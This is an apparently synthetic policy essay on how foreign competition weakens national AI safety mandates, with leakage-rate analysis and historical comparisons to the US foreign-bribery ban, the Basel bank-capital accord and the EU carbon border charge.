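# Foreign competition as a limit on national AI safety rules

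## How foreign rivals can weaken a national AI rule

A national AI safety rule is a legal duty that a country places on AI developers under its jurisdiction. It might require a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities before selling it, to guard the model against theft, or to delay a release until testing ends. Complying takes money and, more importantly, time. These duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most of these companies are American, and their main foreign rivals are Chinese. Of the notable models released in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than 100 experts.

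One argument for regulating AI is that competition makes developers rush, because any developer that slows down alone loses business to the rest. A law that slowed all of them together would let each be careful. But no country's law reaches every developer, and those it misses may take the business that the others give up.

### Competition as the constraint

The markets-bind account is the view that competition, more than corporate law or company purpose, stops AI firms from restraining themselves. If that is right, common reforms to a single firm, such as changing its stated purpose, its board or its directors' duties, will achieve less than reformers hope, however sincere they are.

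The legal scholar Mark Roe's *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition* (2021) argues that competition limits a firm's ability to take on an expensive social purpose. A firm that pays its workers noticeably more than their productivity warrants, for example, must raise its prices or cut its services. If competition prevents both, it loses sales, has trouble raising capital and shrinks. Pressing one such firm to be good is therefore a poor use of effort. The pressure has to bear on the whole industry and, in Roe's phrase, "resemble a tax, paid by all". A level-playing-field mandate, which places a legal duty on all competing developers in a jurisdiction, comes close to such a tax.

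Roe's central thesis concerns firms with market power, which can pay for their purpose out of excess profit and still prosper. The argument that markets constrain firms therefore weakens as competition does. Roe also describes winner-take-all industries, where firms compete fiercely until one wins and only the winner can relax. Although there are only a few frontier AI developers, their industry looks much more like one of these before anyone has won. A developer with a secure lead would have more room, and appeals to its charter or conscience might then have some effect.

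The best evidence from the industry is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a safety pledge. Under the policy for catastrophic risks it first published in 2023, the company, which makes the Claude models, had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem" and separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

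An appendix to the policy ties further commitments to what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard without undue burden, Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay. The company's stated purpose is the same in each case, but the degree of restraint it promises depends on its rivals, as the markets-bind account predicts.

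Anthropic's explanation is not conclusive evidence, because a company that has loosened a promise has an obvious interest in blaming the market. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones press on, "has not yet arisen", so it is responding to pressure it anticipates. Some of its commitments, such as protections against helping amateurs make known chemical and biological weapons, do not depend on competitors. Competition seems to limit caution most when caution means a long delay.

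Staff at other companies describe the same problem. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "each company—and country" as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

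The case for a national mandate has a gap because the mandate doesn't bind foreign firms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. A national law can end this dilemma among the firms it binds, because none of them can race and so none need fear that the others will. But those firms still face the same dilemma with foreign rivals. Bengio and colleagues see the same trade-off between capability and safety at the level of countries, and expect it to be worse where a government believes that others are not adopting comparable measures.

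### Four channels of leakage

Competitive leakage is the part of a rule's effect that a country loses because customers, activity or technical leadership shift to developers the rule does not bind. It can happen in four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

The most obvious way foreign rivals can weaken a national AI rule is by taking customers from domestic firms. Bengio and colleagues point out that a firm that delays a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and the same reasoning applies when those competitors are foreign. A software company in Ohio that wants a better coding model this month can buy access from a foreign developer. If that developer has published an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can run and modify, the company can download it without dealing with the developer.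 A legislature can hold foreign suppliers to the same standard at home by making its rule a condition of sale, but it has much less influence over customers in third countries, such as a buyer in Brazil who is choosing between an American model and a Chinese one.

Developers can also move abroad, or move only their computing work. Bengio and colleagues call relocating to avoid stricter rules regulatory arbitrage, and list it among the problems that are harder to handle without strong international coordination. The most detailed discussion, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), proposes that companies renting out large data centres check who their customers are and what they are training. It warns that a country imposing this alone, even one with a market share as large as America's, might drive both the data-centre companies and their customers to countries with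 looser rules. The big providers already have data centres in many countries, and customers use them remotely, so little might have to move physically. Some governments might court the business, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. The regulating country would lose market share and, as a result, its view of what developers are doing. The risky projects that the rule was meant to catch would have the most reason to leave.

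This argument is based on the structure of the market, not on a count of firms that have left. The theory is also underdeveloped. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theoretic study of how users, AI developers and regulators respond to one another, leaves company relocation and rivalry between regulatory blocs for future models.

Moving abroad to escape a national AI rule may be harder than it sounds. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas AI chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. Governments can find, count and withhold them. A developer can quickly incorporate in a friendlier country, but it still needs tens of thousands of chips and a site with enough power to run them. Sastry and colleagues nonetheless expect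 developers to look for ways round any rule that seriously restricts their access to chips.

Developers can also get around a national rule without leaving the country. An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required them to report training runs above 10^26 operations. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought it impractical to avoid this threshold by splitting a large run into smaller pieces. Each new generation of models needs roughly ten times the computing power of the last, so with the threshold set just above existing models, a developer would have to spread the work over more than ten providers without anyone noticing. Sastry and colleagues, writing the same year, considered massively decentralised training technically infeasible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reopens the question, because newer training methods could let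 developers do frontier-scale work on scattered hardware. It proposes remedies including chip tracking, forensic accounting, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to register smaller clusters. Hiding training at home is illegal, so it is strictly evasion rather than leakage, but the effect on law-abiding competitors is much the same, since they still face a rival that did not slow down.

Foreign developers can also take the technical lead without anyone moving abroad, by carrying on while home firms wait. Two defences of regulation rest on opposite views of the capability lead, the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. In 2023, Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* argued that America's lead over China was big enough to leave time for guardrails. The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) argued almost the reverse in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, that leads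 in AI vanish so quickly that giving up safety to protect one is a bad trade. He cites a gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

The 2023 argument is less convincing now because it relied on a comfortable lead. Abiri's argument has a different weakness. Abiri is right that speed brings little lasting advantage if leads are short, but a modest delay could also erase a short lead. Whether that matters depends on what a country can do with a lead of a few months. It may not matter much if the country would only sell more software, but a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems begin to automate AI research.

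Finally, fear of these effects can lead lawmakers to weaken the rule or never pass it. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. One of his examples is a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, whose backers warned of losing to China. The US House of Representatives passed it in May 2025, but it did not become law. Another is Vice President Vance's speech against excessive regulation in Paris in February 2025. Companies also add to the fear, and Abiri cites 2023 reports that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its rules proved too strict.

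The fear of leakage can weaken a rule even if no leakage occurs, which makes it the hardest of the four to address. A study showing that few customers switch would help only if legislators believed it. Abiri argues that well-designed regulation slows firms much less than they claim, but he relies largely on environmental rules, which economists have generally found to have small effects on competitiveness. That evidence is somewhat reassuring about duties to document and disclose, but less so about a compulsory delay, because frontier developers compete on speed.

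### The leakage rate

Carbon leakage is climate economists' standard measure of how much of a rule's effect is offset abroad. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, defines it as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action divided by the reduction inside them. For any rule, the leakage rate is the increase in the regulated activity that the rule causes abroad divided by the reduction it causes at home.

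A leakage rate of 0 means that no activity moves abroad, so each unit cut at home reduces the world total by one unit. At 0.3, three units start up abroad for every ten that stop at home, so the rule keeps 70% of its effect. At 1, increases abroad fully offset the cuts at home, and the world total doesn't change. Above 1, the world total rises. For example, if a carbon price closes a steel mill that emitted ten tonnes and a dirtier mill abroad emits twelve to replace its output, the rate is 1.2 and world emissions rise by two tonnes.

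The IPCC describes other mechanisms besides relocation. For example, when regulated countries burn less fuel, its world price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, an AI slowdown at home could free chips and engineers for developers elsewhere.

The leakage rate is hard to estimate even for carbon, where a tonne counts the same wherever it is emitted. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) calls it a key parameter that remains subject to significant uncertainty. Economists have estimates for carbon pricing and bank regulation, but AI has no common unit like the tonne. One could count customers, training runs or releases of untested models, and the rate might be 0.1 on one count and above 1 on another. The rate also misses the effect of lawmakers who gut a rule in advance because they fear foreign competition. Such a rule causes little reduction at home and little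 increase abroad, so its leakage rate can be low even though it achieves almost nothing.

### A worked example

The markets-bind argument depends instead on how much of the pressure on a firm a mandate removes. The figures that follow are all invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose an AI company with 100 customers decides, alone, to delay its next model for safety testing. It loses 20 customers, 16 to rivals in the same country and 4 to foreign developers. Economists call the share of a firm's lost customers who go to a given rival the diversion to that rival. Here, diversion is 80% to the domestic rivals combined and 20% to the foreign ones.

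If the law makes every home developer delay, the 4 customers who preferred a foreign model still leave. The other 16 can no longer get a newer model from a home rival, so they must wait or switch to a foreign one. If a quarter of them switch, the company loses 4 more customers, for a total of 8 instead of 20. The mandate has removed 12 of the 20 losses, or 60% of the pressure.

| Share of the 16 who go abroad | Customers lost under the mandate | Pressure removed |
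|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 80% |
| A quarter | 8 | 60% |
| All | 20 | 0% |

The relief from a national mandate is h × (1 − s), where h is the diversion to home rivals when the firm delays alone and s is the share of those customers who go abroad once the home rivals must delay too. The relief cannot exceed h, because the mandate does not retain customers who would have gone abroad anyway.

Nearly everything then turns on s, which is to say on how close a substitute the foreign model is. Price comes into it, and so does trust: a hospital that will not send patient records to a foreign company is not going anywhere, while a start-up that can download open weights for nothing might leave the same day. Less obviously, the foreign model does not have to beat the one under delay. It has to beat the older model that the home company is still selling. If home developers are eight months ahead and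 the law holds them up for three, the best foreign model is still worse than what is already on the shelf, and a customer who cares only about quality has no reason to switch. Stretch the delay to a year and the same customer leaves. A national rule can therefore relieve a good deal of pressure when the delay it imposes is shorter than the capability lead, and much less when it is longer. (The size of China's lag is a matter of dispute and keeps changing.)

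The example also shows why industry and government can see the same rule differently. Suppose there are five such companies. When one delays alone, 4 customers switch to foreign developers. When the law makes all five delay, each loses 8 customers to foreign developers, for a total of 40. Each company is under less pressure than if it had delayed alone, as the rule's supporters promised, but the total loss to foreign developers is ten times as large. A minister who sees only that total has a reason to weaken the rule.

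Investors may leave sooner than customers do, and a firm could keep all 100 of its customers through the delay and still lose the lead.

### Pressure on firms and harm to the public

The debate about foreign competition often merges the question of whether a rule relieves the pressure on firms with the question of whether it reduces harm. The answers can differ widely, as they do in the example above. Under the mandate, 40% of the original pressure remains. But without the rule, all 100 customers would have been using a new model that nobody had properly tested. With it, 92 wait and 8 go to an untested foreign model, so the leakage rate, counted in customers, is 8 divided by 100, or 0.08. An opponent of the law can accurately cite the 40%, and a supporter can accurately cite the 0.08.

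A country can also shield its developers from foreign competition without making foreign models much safer. If it bars foreign models from its market and its own developers sell only at home, those developers face no foreign competition for customers and can test for as long as the law requires. The foreign developer still trains the same model and sells it everywhere else. The ban therefore does very little to reduce the risk that this model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control, since both dangers can cross borders.

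The kind of harm matters at least as much as the leakage rate. Counting customers is a reasonable way to judge a rule on chatbots that give dangerous medical advice, because each person the rule keeps away from a bad model is one fewer at risk. But customer counts are almost useless for a catastrophe that a single model could cause, since one frontier developer not bound by the rule may be enough to cause it.

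Anthropic goes further, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, because the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the terms used above, Anthropic is claiming that leakage can exceed 1. Anthropic is talking about companies, but the objection that American restraint would hand the future to China has the same form. This argument assumes that the developer that pauses is safer than the ones that overtake it, which every developer is inclined to believe of itself. It also assumes that the others can keep going at full speed without it. That is doubtful if capabilities spread from leaders to followers as fast as Abiri thinks, because followers who learn from the leader's models would slow down somewhat when the leader did. The leakage rate could then even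 be negative.

Where harm does cross borders, agreement between countries is the obvious remedy, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it constrains national sovereignty, leaves countries less room to try different rules and see which work, and can take years to negotiate among governments that want different things. A country worried mainly about harms to its own users could reasonably decline to accept these drawbacks.

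## Foreign bribery and bank capital: national rules that became international

The United States has twice imposed a costly rule on its own companies, heard them complain that foreign rivals were exempt, and then persuaded or pressured other countries to adopt a similar one. A ban on bribing foreign officials took twenty years to become an international standard, and minimum capital requirements for banks took about five. In both fields, economists have tried to measure what happens while a rule applies to only some competitors.

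### The American ban on foreign bribery

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, after hundreds of American companies admitted to questionable payments abroad. Its main provision, *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers*, makes it illegal for a company with securities registered in the United States to corruptly offer or pay anything of value to a foreign official to win or keep business. A companion provision covers other American businesses.

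The Act put American companies on an equal footing with each other, since none of them could lawfully win a contract by paying a bribe. But a French engineering firm bidding against them for a power station could still pay one, and several European governments let their companies deduct such bribes from their taxable income.

American business lobbied against the Act for a decade. Gutterman's *Easier Done Than Said* finds that the government did not give way, and argues that the lobbying struggled because companies would have had to defend bribery in public. That finding slightly overstates how firm Congress was. Congress kept the ban, but in 1988 it added an explicit exception for payments that speed up routine official acts, such as issuing a visa or unloading cargo, and new defences for companies accused under the Act.

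In the same 1988 law, Congress urged the president to negotiate an agreement among the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. It also wanted a report within a year on what to do if the talks failed to remove the "competitive disadvantage" of American businesses. The talks took nine years and produced the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention in November 1997. The convention obliges each party to make foreign bribery a crime, and the United States and 32 other countries signed it that December.

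For most of those two decades the American ban was weak in practice. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016), prosecutions were rare until the international agreements and became common afterwards. Prosecutors may have been reluctant to punish American companies for something their foreign competitors could do legally. If so, foreign competition weakened the ban even though it remained law.

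### What the ban cost American companies

The economist James Hines tested the companies' complaint in *Forbidden Payment* (1995). He found that four indicators of American business activity in bribe-prone countries fell sharply after 1977, and concluded that the Act had weakened American firms without significantly reducing the importance of bribery. His conclusion implies that foreign rivals took the contracts and paid the bribes, which would put the leakage rate for bribery close to 1.

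Other economists have doubted that the loss was so large. Shang-Jin Wei (2000), in *How Taxing Is Corruption on International Investors?*, found that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but not clearly more than investors from other rich countries did. If the Act had been a serious handicap, Americans should have avoided those countries more. Hines's comparison also spans a debt crisis that hit many poorer countries. Such a sharp effect is a little surprising for a law that prosecutors seldom used, though cautious lawyers might explain it. American companies probably lost some business, but the amount is uncertain even though economists have had decades to study the rule.

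The Act also binds many foreign companies. This extraterritorial reach, the application of a country's law to conduct or companies outside its territory, comes partly from how the Act defines who must comply. A German company that registers its shares for trading in New York is covered in the same way as an American one. In 1998, when Congress brought American law into line with the Convention, it extended the ban to other foreign companies and individuals who act to further a bribe while on American soil.

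The best-known case is Siemens, a German engineering company that Germany and the United States punished in parallel in 2008. The OECD has since analysed 31 such coordinated cases, the latest from March 2026 (anticor.world, 2026). These cases can take more than a decade. BizJet, an American aircraft-maintenance company owned by Germany's Lufthansa, agreed in 2012 to pay $11.8 million over bribes in Latin America. Police arrested one of its former managers in Panama in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty that October (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*, 2026).

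This gave foreign companies with business in the United States a reason to want their competitors bound too. It has much less effect on a company that neither raises money nor operates there.

### The exporters outside and the 2025 pause

China, the world's largest exporter of goods, has never joined the Convention, and neither have India and Singapore. China has had its own law against foreign bribery since 2011, but the OECD's examiners do not review how China enforces it. An American company bidding against a Chinese one for a port or a mine can therefore make much the same complaint that American companies made about European firms in the 1980s.

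President Trump made that complaint official in February 2025 in the White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025). He wrote that prosecuting Americans for "routine business practices in other nations" harmed the country's competitiveness and therefore its security. He directed the Attorney General to open no new cases for 180 days, with individual exceptions, and to issue guidelines prioritizing American competitiveness. He did not name China, but he singled out critical minerals and deep-water ports as areas where American companies needed an advantage, and Chinese companies are among the strongest competitors in both.

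The pause lasted four months. In June 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors in new guidelines to concentrate on criminal cartels, national security and serious misconduct, and to consider whether a bribe had deprived American companies of a fair chance to compete. The last instruction makes competition a reason to pursue foreign companies that bribe, whereas in the February order it was a reason to go easier on American ones.

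Enforcement fell, but the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) observes that prosecutions continued despite some predictions that they would end. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review* counts seven Justice Department actions in 2025, only two of them against companies, and reports the lowest level of announced activity since the firm began tracking it in 2010. According to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026), prosecutors dropped some cases just before trial but also obtained the first indictment of a corporation in 15 years.

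Enforcement in 2026 was also mixed. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that by July the Justice Department was still enforcing the Act but trying to dismiss some prominent cases it had inherited. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases, had not yet started any that year. In November the department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a newer law aimed at foreign officials who demand bribes, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026).

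Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, judges that the pause, together with staffing cuts and reversals on sanctions, weakened American enforcement and leadership. The 2025 figures support him on enforcement, though one year is a short record when cases can take as long as BizJet's. On leadership, Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that European countries will uphold the norms even without the United States. If they do, the Convention will have lasted longer than the enthusiasm of the United States, which asked for it, and no purely national rule could have done that.

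### Bank capital and the Basel Accord

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners have at stake, rather than money borrowed from depositors and others. Losses fall on capital first, so a bank with more of it is less likely to fail. But raising money from shareholders usually costs a bank more than borrowing does, so a bank required to hold more capital must charge more for its loans or make fewer of them. A competitor with a lower requirement can then undercut it.

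In the early 1980s large American banks had far too little capital for the risks they had taken. The nine largest had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, none of which could keep up its payments, as the political scientist Thomas Oatley recounts in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. The American government wanted the International Monetary Fund to lend to these countries so that they could pay the banks. That required $8.4 billion from Congress, which agreed but demanded tighter bank regulation in return. The banks objected that Japanese rivals with looser capital rules were already beating them.

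The result was the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983. Oatley writes that Congress linked higher capital requirements at home to the completion of an international agreement, but the text of the law is less conditional. Its *Capital adequacy* section in the U.S. Code requires American regulators to set minimum levels of capital, regardless of what other countries do. It also instructs the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen theirs. American banks therefore had no guarantee that foreign requirements would rise too.

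International talks on bank capital moved slowly until January 1987, when American regulators and the Bank of England announced a common standard they had agreed on between themselves. Ambitious international banks needed to operate in both New York and London, and the proposal carried an implied threat that banks from countries that stayed out might have trouble entering or expanding in either city. Japan joined the talks within months. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial powers, published a draft in December 1987 and the final Basel Accord in July 1988.

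The Accord required internationally active banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, after weighting the assets for risk. An ordinary company loan counted in full, a mortgage at 50%, a loan to a bank in an OECD country at 20%, and a loan to an OECD government at zero. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital to lend $100 million to a company, $4 million to lend the same amount in mortgages, and none to lend it to the French government.

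### Whether Japan gained too

According to one account of the Basel Accord, every country would benefit from safer banks, but a country that raised its capital requirement alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage, so each waited until they could all raise requirements together. On this account, the Accord solved the same dilemma that AI companies describe.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject that account. They argue that the United States proposed an international rule to settle a domestic dispute between Congress and the banks, and designed it to shift income from Japanese commercial banks to American ones. In their view, the Accord offered no joint gain, and Japan accepted it only because American power over financial markets meant it could not carry on as before.

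The order of events supports them, at least about the motive. American banks complained about Japan before the talks, Japanese banks had captured over a third of international lending during the 1980s, and agreement came soon after the threat. Japan did win a concession, however, that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of their capital. In a booming stock market that made the new standard much cheaper to meet, which suggests that the negotiators were bargaining over how much it would cost Japan's banks. The concession lost much of its value when Japanese share prices collapsed from 1990.

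The claim that there was no joint gain is harder to establish. A rule can cost Japanese banks money and still benefit Japanese depositors and taxpayers, who would otherwise pay for a bank failure. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standards, most without a threat like the one in 1987. Some presumably thought the standards were sensible, and others may have feared that foreign lenders would distrust banks that did not follow them.

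In a later article, Oatley also questions whether the Accord made banks safer at all. A loan to a start-up carried the same weight as a loan to a top-rated corporation, so banks had a reason to lend to the start-up at a higher interest rate. Banks also repackaged good loans as securities and moved them off their books, which left the worse ones behind. The Federal Reserve estimated that these securities amounted to more than 25% of the total assets of the ten largest American banks. In Japan, some banks that had first aimed for the international 8% later switched to a domestic requirement of 4%.

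Governments found these faults hard to correct, because every change would help some countries' banks and hurt others'. German authorities delayed a revision to protect their banks' advantage, and European governments fought the United States over letting banks use their own risk ratings. Oatley proposes that countries agree on broad objectives, write their own detailed rules and review one another's. His advice seems more relevant to AI than to banking, because a safety test written into an international agreement could be out of date before states agreed on a replacement.

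### How much lending leaked in Britain

The Accord set a minimum, and a country that went above it still faced competition from countries that did not. Britain exceeded the minimum for years. Foreign banks in London could operate either through a subsidiary, which had to follow British capital requirements, or through a branch, which followed those of its home country. Two banks lending to the same customers could therefore be under different rules. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used this difference to measure leakage between 1998 and 2007.

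The study covers 104 banks that were subject to British capital requirements, including 56 foreign subsidiaries, and 173 foreign branches that were not. The British regulator set a separate minimum for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23% and averaging 10.8%, whereas the branches' home countries typically required 8% of all banks. The regulator sometimes changed a bank's minimum, and the study uses 132 such changes.

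A regulator might raise the capital minimum for banks that are lending too fast or whose loans are going bad, and a later fall in lending could then have nothing to do with the rule. Aiyar and colleagues argue that this was unlikely because the British regulator based its decisions mainly on a bank's organisation and reporting systems. They also found almost no connection between recent changes in a bank's condition and changes in its requirement.

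They first found that the regulated banks cut lending when their capital requirements rose. They then matched each foreign branch with the regulated banks' lending in the industries it served. To isolate the rule's effect, they used only the part of the change in the regulated banks' lending that changes in capital requirements could explain. When that lending fell by 1%, the branches' lending rose by about 3%.

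Because the branches were much smaller than the regulated banks, that 3% replaced only part of the lending the banks had withdrawn. The average regulated bank had £9.5 billion of loans and the average branch £630 million, but there were 173 branches and 104 regulated banks. The leakage rate is therefore about 3 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104), which Aiyar and colleagues put at 32.9%, so the rule kept about two-thirds of its effect.

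The true figure is probably higher, because companies could also borrow directly from banks abroad or sell bonds. Aiyar and colleagues still expect branches to account for most of the leakage, since lenders usually need local knowledge of their borrowers. An AI developer needs far less local knowledge to serve a customer in another country, so 33% is a poor guide to the leakage from an AI rule. It does show that a rule can be useful despite substantial leakage.

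Aiyar and colleagues report another result, in a footnote, that is less encouraging for a national mandate. In preliminary tests, regulated banks did not significantly change their lending when other regulated banks' requirements changed. The replacement lending seems to have come from the branches, which had lower requirements, rather than from domestic rivals. In the terms of the earlier worked example, diversion to home rivals was low, so applying the same requirement to all home banks would have relieved little of the pressure on each. The tests are too limited to settle the point, but they are a reason to measure where a firm's customers would go before promising that a national mandate will relieve the pressure on it.

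Bank regulators have a partial remedy, called reciprocity. Basel III, the 2010 revision of the standards, lets a country require banks to hold extra capital during a credit boom. When one country raises this requirement, regulators elsewhere apply the same increase to their own banks' lending there, up to an agreed limit. The increase then gives foreign branches no capital advantage, and the country can tighten its rule without waiting for every other country to do the same.

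### Time, leverage and checking compliance

The bribery agreement took much longer partly because it had to be a treaty, and each country then had to add a new criminal offence to its law. The Basel Accord was an understanding among supervisors, who could largely carry it out with powers they already had. American regulators were still constrained, however. Lavelle's *U.S. Foreign Policy and the Governance of Finance* describes how the division of authority among Congress, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve makes it harder for the United States to act as a unit in such bodies.

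Leverage over foreign companies probably mattered more than the legal form of the agreements. In 1987 the United States and Britain controlled access to two markets that Japanese banks could not easily do without. The United States had no comparable leverage over European exporters in the 1980s, because it could not, for example, shut a French firm out of a contract in Indonesia. Its strongest tool against foreign bribery is prosecuting companies with American listings or operations, which it began to do regularly only after the Convention existed. Such prosecutions still give it little leverage over the Chinese companies that now worry American exporters most.

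Compliance was also easier to check in banking. A bank calculates its capital ratio from its accounts, which supervisors were already inspecting. A bank could report a healthy ratio and still be riskier than it looked, as the repackaged loans showed, but supervisors at least had a common figure to examine.

Bribes are secret, and *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, a study of the agreement's effect on trade, suggests that they are easier to hide in deals for specialised goods, such as infrastructure and defence projects. The parties to the Convention therefore check one another's laws and prosecutions rather than the bribes themselves. Examiners visit a country, question officials, companies and outside critics, and publish a report with recommendations, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, has called this the "gold standard"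 of monitoring.

According to the OECD, a country that persistently falls short can expect a letter to its ministers, then perhaps a visit from a high-level delegation or a public statement of concern. Slovenia received such a delegation in February 2025. The following month, other parties expressed concern about Trump's order, and the working group invited the United States to report back in June (OECD 2025). The Justice Department issued its new guidelines that June, two months before the order's deadline. The timing is only weak evidence that the group's pressure worked.

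The only penalty these steps impose on a country is embarrassment. The OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026) reports significant gaps in enforcement and uneven progress across countries. Prosecution counts are also hard to interpret, since a country with none may have honest exporters or prosecutors who don't look for bribery.

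## The EU carbon price and its border charge

The European Union began charging factories and power stations for their carbon dioxide in 2005, when most of their foreign competitors paid nothing. It protected its heavy industry with free permits, and in January 2026 it started to replace them with a charge on imports. Since 2005, economists have looked for evidence of leakage, the movement of production and its emissions to countries with weaker climate rules. The border charge is an obvious model for a country that wants foreign AI developers to bear the same costs as its own.

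### The carbon price and free allowances

The EU Emissions Trading System limits the total emissions of more than 12,000 plants in 31 countries (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, 2024). Regulators issue one allowance for each tonne under the limit, and every plant must hand in an allowance for each tonne it emits. Plants that run short buy spare allowances from other plants, and this trade sets the price of carbon.

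Suppose an allowance to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide costs €80 and a mill emits two tonnes for each tonne of steel. The mill's steel now costs €160 a tonne more to make, while a mill in a country without a carbon price pays nothing extra. European carmakers may start buying from the foreign mill, which burns more coal to meet the orders. A company that owns mills in both places can produce more at the foreign one or build its next furnace there. Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, calls this the competitiveness channel. Emissions abroad also rise through a separate channel, a fall in world fuel prices, which governments have mostly not tried to prevent.

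The EU's first remedy was to give manufacturers most of their allowances free. Companies can sell allowances they don't use, so a steelmaker with a fixed number of free allowances could close its mill, sell them all and import steel instead. Since 2013 the EU has made this much less attractive by tying the number of free allowances to output. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the general formula, in which a company's free allowances equal its output multiplied by a benchmark for emissions per unit and by an assistance factor that can be higher for industries likely to move abroad.

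If the benchmark is 1.5 tonnes, the mill above gets 1.5 free allowances for each tonne of steel and has to buy 0.5. Moving a tonne of production abroad then saves it €40 instead of €160. But it still saves the full €80 for every tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids by making the same steel more cleanly.

These free allowances work like a production subsidy, so they help European firms in export markets as well as at home (Ambec 2024). But governments give up auction revenue, and steel stays cheap enough that builders have little reason to use less of it.

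### The border charge

The replacement is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). A border adjustment is a charge on imports equal to the cost that a domestic rule imposes on home producers. CBAM applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. These sectors produce roughly half of the emissions under the EU carbon price, according to *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade* (Vriz, Taschini and colleagues, 2026).

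The foreign plant calculates the emissions from making the goods, and an accredited verifier checks the figure. If there is no verified figure, the importer can use a default value that the European Commission publishes. The importer declares its total for the year, subtracts an amount for any carbon price paid abroad, and buys certificates for the rest at a price that follows the EU allowance price.

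From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report. They have owed money on goods brought in since January 2026 but will not buy the first certificates until 2027. The charge starts small because EU producers still get 97.5% of their former free allowances in 2026, and importers get a matching reduction. In the steel example, an imported tonne with the same emissions would owe about €43 in 2026 and the full €160 once free allowances end. The European Parliament's *Carbon leakage* gives 2034 as the end of the changeover.

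EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on 1 December to strengthen the border charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). AiSeek's *CBAM agreement adds 417 downstream product codes from 1 January 2028* (2026) reports that the added codes would cover goods containing a lot of steel or aluminium. Without this change, a company can avoid the charge on foreign steel by importing a finished product made from it.

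Vriz and colleagues linked Indian steelmakers' export records to estimates of each firm's emissions. High-emission firms significantly cut their sales to the EU during the reporting phase, before any charge was due, while low-emission firms maintained theirs. The EU wanted this shift, but it reduces world emissions only if the high-emission firms did not sell the same steel elsewhere.

China has a lot of room to send its cleaner goods to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Neder (2026) calculates in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that the steel China sells to the EU under the charge is only 0.8% of its flat steel production. If all of China's covered exports have average emissions, the charge on them will be about €1.4 billion a year by 2034. If Chinese companies send Europe their cleanest products, the charge falls to €303 million and they gain €147 million overall, because prices in Europe will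 have risen. They could do much of this by redirecting clean steel that they already make, which would not reduce China's emissions.

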